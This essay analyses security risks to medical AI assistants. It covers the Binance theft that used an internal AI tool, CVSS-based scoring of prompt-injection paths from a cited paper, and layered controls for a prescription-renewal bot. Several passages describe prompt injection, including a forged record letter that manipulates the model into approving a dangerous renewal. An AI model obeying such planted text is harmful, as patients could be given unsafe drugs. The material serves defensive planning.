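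### Whether a break-in is still the cheapest route

The known thefts from medical AI companies support the second premise, because they didn't require an attack on a model. The criminals who broke into Lena Health say they used an unpatched flaw, and those who broke into Xsolis used phishing.

However, typing a manipulative message into a public chatbot takes even less effort than phishing. Criminals may have left medical chatbots alone mainly because, until recently, most held no records and couldn't take any action, so there was little to gain. Companies are now connecting them to records, and one in Utah handles prescription renewals. The thefts of 2024 and 2025 are therefore a weaker guide to the next few years than they seem.

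The second and third premises are also in tension. Suppose a gang can get prescriptions from a clinic with a stolen password, at a cost of $300 in time and tools, or by manipulating the clinic's chatbot, at a cost of $1,000. It will use the password. If the clinic then introduces passkeys and faster patching, which raise the cost of a break-in to $5,000, the unchanged chatbot becomes the cheaper route.

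The clinic is still better off, because the gang has to spend $1,000 instead of $300 and may choose another victim. But raising the cost of a break-in to $10,000 would add no protection against this gang. The argument depends more on the fourth premise as standard controls work better.

### How well the controls close it

The third premise is true of many individual attacks. Multi-factor authentication defeated the password guessing that Telekom Security observed, and a single firewall rule would have kept strangers out of Catholic Health's exposed database.

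The strongest objection is that organisations rarely have these controls working everywhere at once. Many also patch too slowly, and a hospital that does everything right can still lose its data through a supplier. The controls therefore narrow the attack route rather than close it, and AI is now affecting how narrow it stays.

By 2026, AI could do some of the skilled work of a break-in, such as finding errors in encryption software, and Verizon saw early signs that attackers were using it. This makes ordinary intrusion easier, which supports the second premise but weakens the third.

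Suppose a hospital takes 43 days to install a patch, the median in Verizon's data, and attackers need 30 days to work out how to use the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 42 days, more than three times as long, even though it patches just as quickly.

AI makes attacks on the model easier too, as Sakib and colleagues found when they used AI to reword planted passages. So it's hard to predict which route will be easiest for attackers in two years.

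Defenders can use the same AI, and they have some advantages. A software maker can search its own source code for flaws before release, while an outsider often has only the finished program. One fix can then protect every customer. A hospital can also use AI to check its firewall rules for gaps or its account list for logins that lack a second factor.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix. If AI finds 60 flaws a month in a hospital's software and the staff can test and install only 20 patches, the backlog grows by 40 every month. A large AI company that runs its own servers may be able to patch them within hours, but a rural hospital with two IT staff and equipment that can't go offline during treatment will take much longer. AI may therefore give well-staffed defenders an advantage over attackers, but give attackers an advantage over small clinics.

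### The Binance theft

Attackers can also make use of AI that belongs to the victim. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of its internal AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence from the company's incident report:

- In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his logins, but the attackers had already learned what he worked on and with whom.
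- In September, a fake recruiter contacted a second engineer. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and the AI tool to take over systems belonging to two developers who worked on Binance's wallets.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of one cryptocurrency, and then they moved on to others.

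The encryption apparently worked. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The thieves could submit withdrawals to a service that was already authorized to sign them, much as a thief with an administrator's password gets readable records from an encrypted database.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the hack was the victim's AI. He lists the other steps, including a reused login and an overly broad permission, and says "none of it required a model". This partly supports the case for standard controls, since tighter permissions might have stopped the theft. Segal describes the AI tool only as part of how the attackers reached two more computers, so they might have managed without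 it.

Adopting AI can weaken standard controls. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*, Binance's co-chief executive said in November that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's AI push. These weren't necessarily the permissions that the thieves used. Hospitals face the same temptation, because an AI assistant for staff is more useful if it can open every record and run tasks on every server. If a hospital allows this, an intruder who takes over one doctor's computer could ask the assistant for data that the doctor's own account can't reach.

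The case is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that US law enforcement blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, though North Korea denies it. A state-backed group can spend five months preparing for a prize of $6.3 billion, and no clinic has anything that valuable to steal. A hospital should still expect criminals who won't prepare for that long to try the easier parts of the plan, such as the fake recruiter.

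### Attacks that need no break-in

The fourth premise holds for several attacks on the model. An intruder has to get past access controls to replace a stored model file or give the orchestrator false tasks. But a patient already has permission to use the chat, and a hospital accepts letters from outside, so an attack through either one doesn't have to get past those controls.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, offer a way to test the premise. In this March paper they score how easily an attacker could complete each step of an attack on a healthcare assistant. They use the exploitability formula from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security staff use to rate software flaws:

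E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Each factor has a few fixed values, and a higher number means an easier attack:

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must be | 0.85 over the internet, down to 0.20 for touching the machine |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | 0.77 if not, 0.44 if so |
| PR, privileges required | What account the attacker needs | 0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary one, 0.27 for an administrator's |
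| UI, user interaction | Whether another person has to do something | 0.85 if not, 0.62 if so |

The maximum score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, for an attack with the easiest value for every factor. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, the score falls to 2.84. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a similar known software flaw and use its values.

They divide prompt injection into two steps. The attacker needs a way to get text to the model, and then the text has to work. There are five ways in:

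| Way in | Score | Control | Score with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on a user's computer | 3.89 | Tying each session to a known device | 1.62 |
| A stolen user login | 2.84 | Multi-factor authentication and short-lived tokens | 0.71 |
| A malicious user with a genuine account | 2.84 | Limits on what each type of user may do | 1.23 |
| Intercepting a web connection | 2.22 | Stricter TLS settings | 1.62 |
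| A stolen API key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |

An attacker will choose the easiest way in, so the first step gets the highest score in the column. The attacker must complete both steps, so the whole path gets the lower of the two steps' scores. With no controls, the easiest way in and the injection both score 3.89, so the path also scores 3.89.

With all five controls, the easiest way in and the path both score 1.62. If the company instead leaves the ways in alone and adds guardrails, the injection's score falls to 2.22, and so does the path's. In this model, a mostly standard set of controls does more against prompt injection than guardrails do. Such controls also help against attacks on the orchestrator, where signed instructions, stronger checks between servers and limits on who can write to its memory lower the score from 3.89 to 1.62.

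This supports the fourth premise well, but it depends on the row for malicious users. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that limits on each type of user would force an attacker to get a high-level account. That makes sense for a hospital's internal tool, where a receptionist may have no reason to use the functions that affect treatment. But a patient-facing chatbot has to accept text from every patient, even if the hospital limits which records it opens for each one.

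The following scores are this reference's own calculation, using Nagaraja and Bahsi's values. It keeps their controls on the other four ways in and leaves the chat open:

| Service | Easiest way in | Injection | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients log in and type freely | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Anyone types freely without a login | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Patients log in, with guardrails | 2.84 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
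| Patients log in, with guardrails and human approval | 2.84 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The calculation in the first two rows leaves out one of the paper's rules. Nagaraja and Bahsi count the injection as complex if at least half of the ways in are complex. After hardening the other four, three of the five ways in are complex, so under that rule the injection and both services would each score 2.22.

The rule makes sense for an intruder who could lose access at any moment, such as one relying on an intercepted connection. It doesn't fit a patient at her own keyboard, because making someone else's connection harder to intercept doesn't make her message harder to write. But even with the rule, 2.22 is well above the 1.62 that the paper gives for a fully hardened system.

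So the fourth premise is false for a chatbot that patients can talk to freely. If it needs no login, hardening the other ways in doesn't lower the score unless the rule applies. Human approval is also more valuable for such a chatbot. It lowers the path's score from 2.22 to 1.62 when a patient types freely, but doesn't improve it in the paper's own scenario, where the ways in already hold it down to 1.62. Approval is also the only control for this path that Nagaraja and Bahsi put at the top of their four-level cost scale, because it needs staff for as long as the service runs.

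Nagaraja and Bahsi call these scores mainly "a ranking and comparison tool". They are useful for deciding which control to add next, but they don't measure how safe a patient is. They aren't probabilities, so a fall from 3.89 to 1.62 doesn't mean that 58% fewer attacks succeed. Attack complexity has only two values, so a guardrail that stops half of all injections and one that stops 95% could both produce a score of 2.22. Logging and monitoring may end an attack early, but they don't change the score because they don't make any single attempt harder. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement about which software flaws resemble each step.

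### Limiting what a successful attack can do

People can doubt the sufficiency argument and still think hospitals should use AI. A third view is that prevention will sometimes fail, so the company must limit the damage in advance. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes this view of prompt injection. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, take a similar position on medical AI. They argue that AI systems that can carry out a series of steps have a greater need for limited permissions, auditable records, error recovery and a way to hand a case to a human. They base this recommendation on a broad review rather than a test.

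Nagaraja and Bahsi's comparison leaves out most of the benefit of limiting damage because it holds harm constant. Their full score is the exploitability score plus 3.60 for harm, rounded up, so prompt injection starts at 7.5 out of 10. Hardening all five ways in lowers the score to 5.3.

If a company reduces the harm from "high" to "low" and does nothing to prevent the injection, the harm part of the same formula falls from 3.60 to 1.41, and the full score again comes to 5.3. The exact match is a coincidence of the weights and the rounding, so it doesn't prove the two approaches are equally good. But a company that compares only ways to prevent an attack could miss an option that scores just as well.

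In a hypothetical clinic, an AI assistant handles 200 prescription renewal requests a day. A woman with a potassium level of 6.1 asks for more lisinopril, and a forged letter in her record causes the model to classify that level as harmless. The clinic has four ways to limit the damage.

Under least privilege, the assistant can open only the logged-in patient's medication list and recent lab results. It can request a renewal but can't edit a prescription.

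An ordinary program checks every request against fixed limits before it goes any further. The drug and dose must match a prescription a clinician has already written, the supply can't exceed 30 days, and the last supply must have nearly run out. The program rejects requests for controlled drugs, and it sends a lisinopril request to a doctor if the latest potassium level is missing or above 5.5. It reads the level directly from the lab record, so the forged letter has no effect on this check.

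Code can't handle everything. It would accept a falsified potassium level, and it can't judge symptoms that a patient mentions only in conversation.

Before approving the assistant's recommendation, a doctor sees the potassium result and the original prescription next to it, because a summary written by a manipulated model may leave out a fact the doctor needs.

As a fallback, the clinic saves a list every night of the prescription renewals due in the next week, on a computer that the assistant can't reach. If staff have to switch the assistant off, they can work through the list by phone. The clinic practises this twice a year so that nobody hesitates to switch the assistant off for fear that patients will run out of tablets.

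These layers work better together than separately. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of manipulating the model and the doctor misses one manipulated request in ten. If the two failures are independent, 2% of attempts get through. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the program locks the account after three refusals, the chance falls to about 6%. The real figure could be higher, because a convincing fake note from a specialist might deceive both the model and the doctor.

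Even a successful attacker gets only a month's supply of a drug the patient already takes. That hardly matters for a mild skin cream, but a month of lisinopril could kill a patient whose potassium level is 6.1. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in their companion paper, rate recoverable harm to one patient at 3 out of 5 and life-threatening harm at 5, and limiting quantity alone doesn't lower this case from 5 to 3. The clinic has to set limits for each drug, with a pharmacist's help.

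Containment is hardest for stolen data. According to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), Binance rebuilt its systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. It also used its own funds to replace 98% of the affected assets (Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist*, 2026). A clinic can't make a published diagnosis private again, so it has to limit the damage before a theft by giving the assistant less data and deleting old conversations.

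### What containment costs

The largest demand is on doctors' time. Reviewing 200 requests at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, most of a doctor's working day. If the clinic sends only the riskiest fifth to a doctor, the review takes 80 minutes, but the other 160 requests then depend on the model and the code.

Doctors also get tired, and they learn to stop looking because nearly every request is genuine. If one request in 1,000 is manipulated, a doctor who reviews 200 a day will see about one per five-day week. A doctor who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so frequent agreement with the AI doesn't prove that doctors are paying attention. The clinic can test their attention by occasionally inserting fake, obviously dangerous requests that are never sent to the pharmacy, and counting how many the doctors catch. If they miss four out of ten, their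 approval protects patients much less than the clinic assumed.

A patient who asks for a renewal on Friday night may have to wait until Monday. For insulin, that delay could be more dangerous than an unjustified renewal. The clinic could let the program automatically issue a three-day supply of such drugs, provided the dose matches the existing prescription. This would cover the weekend, and an attacker could still obtain very little.

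Strict limits also cause false alarms. If a hospital has just changed a patient's dose and her clinic's record is out of date, the program will refuse a valid request. Attackers can exploit the limits too, for example by using a stolen login to trigger three refusals and lock a patient out of her account. They could also send doctors hundreds of fake requests, forcing them to hurry through the genuine ones. Limits on each account make this harder, but locked-out patients still need a phone number that a person answers.

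Least privilege makes the assistant less capable. If it can't access a patient's kidney tests, it can't warn her that a drug may be unsafe for her kidneys.

A clinic that can't afford enough reviewers can shorten the list of drugs the assistant handles. It would automate fewer renewals, but its doctors could still review the risky ones properly.
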